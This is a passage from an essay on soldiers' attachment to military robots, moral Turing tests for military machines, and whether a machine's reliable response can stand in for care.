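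### Soldiers who name their robots

Some soldiers already treat robots a little like comrades. For *The Quiet Professional*, Carpenter (2013) interviewed 23 American bomb-disposal personnel about the robots they worked with. Many had named their robots, choosing names such as Fido, or Ed after an operator called Edison. One sergeant called his robot Elly and coaxed it with "C'mon honey" while it took explosives apart. After a bomb destroyed another man's robot, a sign appeared with his name on it and the question "Why did you kill me?" A Navy man said that a robot had "given its life" to save his team, and called it a "poor little fella". In Business Insider's *Some Soldiers Are So Attached To Their Battle Robots They Hold Funerals*, Carpenter says some soldiers told her they had held a funeral for a robot.

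But everyone she interviewed defined the robot as a tool or a machine. They often spoke of anger and frustration, usually because the robot had lost its radio link or started to spin in circles. They made most of their jokes about robots as people consciously, and some said they joked out of boredom and loneliness. Several spoke of the robot as an extension of themselves, and one said you could tell an operator's attitude from how his robot worked. So part of the affection may be for the colleague at the controls.

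Carpenter reports that danger to a robot did not affect the operators' decisions. The sergeant who worked with Elly said he would always risk a robot before a person. He was still reluctant to lose one whose quirks he had learned over four months, but his reason was practical.

The study is small, and Carpenter says one can't generalise from it to all bomb-disposal teams. The operators steered their robots remotely, so we can learn little from their answers about machines that act on their own. But the interviews make it fairly clear that people can feel something for a machine without believing it feels anything for them. Carpenter calls this a "one-way social model", because the robots can't return social signals.

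Dan Maurer, a US Army lawyer, imagined a more capable machine in 2017 remarks published by the Modern War Institute. The droid, Joe, serves in an infantry squad. He carries ammunition, treats the wounded, stands guard all night and can tell a dirty joke, but he can't suffer, feel comradeship or disobey his programming. Maurer asks whether a soldier should risk his life to rescue Joe, and whether soldiers owe duties to one another because of who they are or because of what they do.

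If the duties depended only on what someone does, Joe would deserve a great deal. That seems wrong, because a wounded private still has a claim to be rescued when he can no longer fight, and a droid that can't be hurt or afraid has nothing comparable to lose. Maurer would rather see soldiers become irrationally attached to a droid than become mechanical. This view has some merit, but only as long as nobody dies trying to rescue a droid.

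### A Turing test for military morality

Joe can converse like a member of the squad, so one might try to test his morality through conversation too. In Alan Turing's test, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Colin Allen and colleagues proposed a moral version in 2000, and a later proposal adapts it to the military as a starting point for comparing ways to program moral machines. The later proposal favours a mixture of written principles and learning, but expresses doubt that a computer could acquire practical wisdom, the ability to see what a particular situation requires.

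In such a test, an officer might ask a sergeant and a machine what they would do about the soldiers at the funeral, and why. The machine would pass if she couldn't tell its answers from the sergeant's.

Asaro is sceptical of moral Turing tests, which he attributes to thinking about morality and minds too abstractly. The tests also have more specific problems. Real soldiers vary in how ethical they are, as the Army's survey in Iraq showed, and a machine could pass by imitating one who regards every civilian as an insurgent. Such a test also measures what a machine writes, which may differ from what it does with a weapon. And it is no longer very hard to pass, because today's language models can write movingly about grief and loyalty whether or not these would affect their decisions.

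A better test would use two kinds of paired cases. In the first kind, the cases would look different but involve the same relationship, such as men burying a friend and men digging a friend out of rubble. In the second, they would look alike but involve different relationships, such as a medic bending over a wounded man and a thief going through his pockets. A machine that acted correctly across many new pairs would have learned something about relationships, even if it had never felt anything. If it failed, critics who say that understanding comes only from taking part in relationships would have the evidence they now lack.

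### Whether a reliable response is enough

Even a perfect score would not satisfy people who think that caring for someone means responding to their need because they matter to you. On this view, nobody can matter to a machine that has nothing at stake, however strong the soldier's affection for it. In Noddings's terms, the soldier may be willing to receive care, but the robot isn't giving any.

This seems right as an account of care, but the machine's help may still have value, and for some tasks a reliable response may be all that anyone needs. A paramedic may feel nothing for a man whose bleeding she stops, but he has no complaint if she stops it properly. A robot that brings prisoners water on time serves them better than a guard who pities them but forgets to bring it. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that engineers should make military robots sensitive to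 moral considerations and responsive to criticism and blame, although the robots would feel no pain. Such a robot could change its conduct after a complaint without feeling sorry.

The reply works best when people know in advance what someone needs and can check whether the machine has provided it. It works less well when part of what someone needs is another person. A dying marine may want someone with him who will remember him, and even a robot that says the right things can't give him that.

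Decisions to kill fall somewhere in between. A rule that stopped a robot from firing would have saved the man in his bath just as a soldier's pity would have. But someone would have had to write that rule beforehand, or train the robot on cases enough like his. The soldiers in Walzer's stories were often moved by something nobody would have thought to list, such as a man holding up his trousers. A robot can therefore copy mercy in situations that people can foresee. Tests with new pairs of cases would measure how far it could go beyond those.

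Believing too early that a machine cares is also dangerous. Asaro warns that people who prematurely treat robots as moral agents may avoid responsibility for what they use the robots to do. An officer who thinks her weapon cares about civilians may check less carefully whether it spares them.
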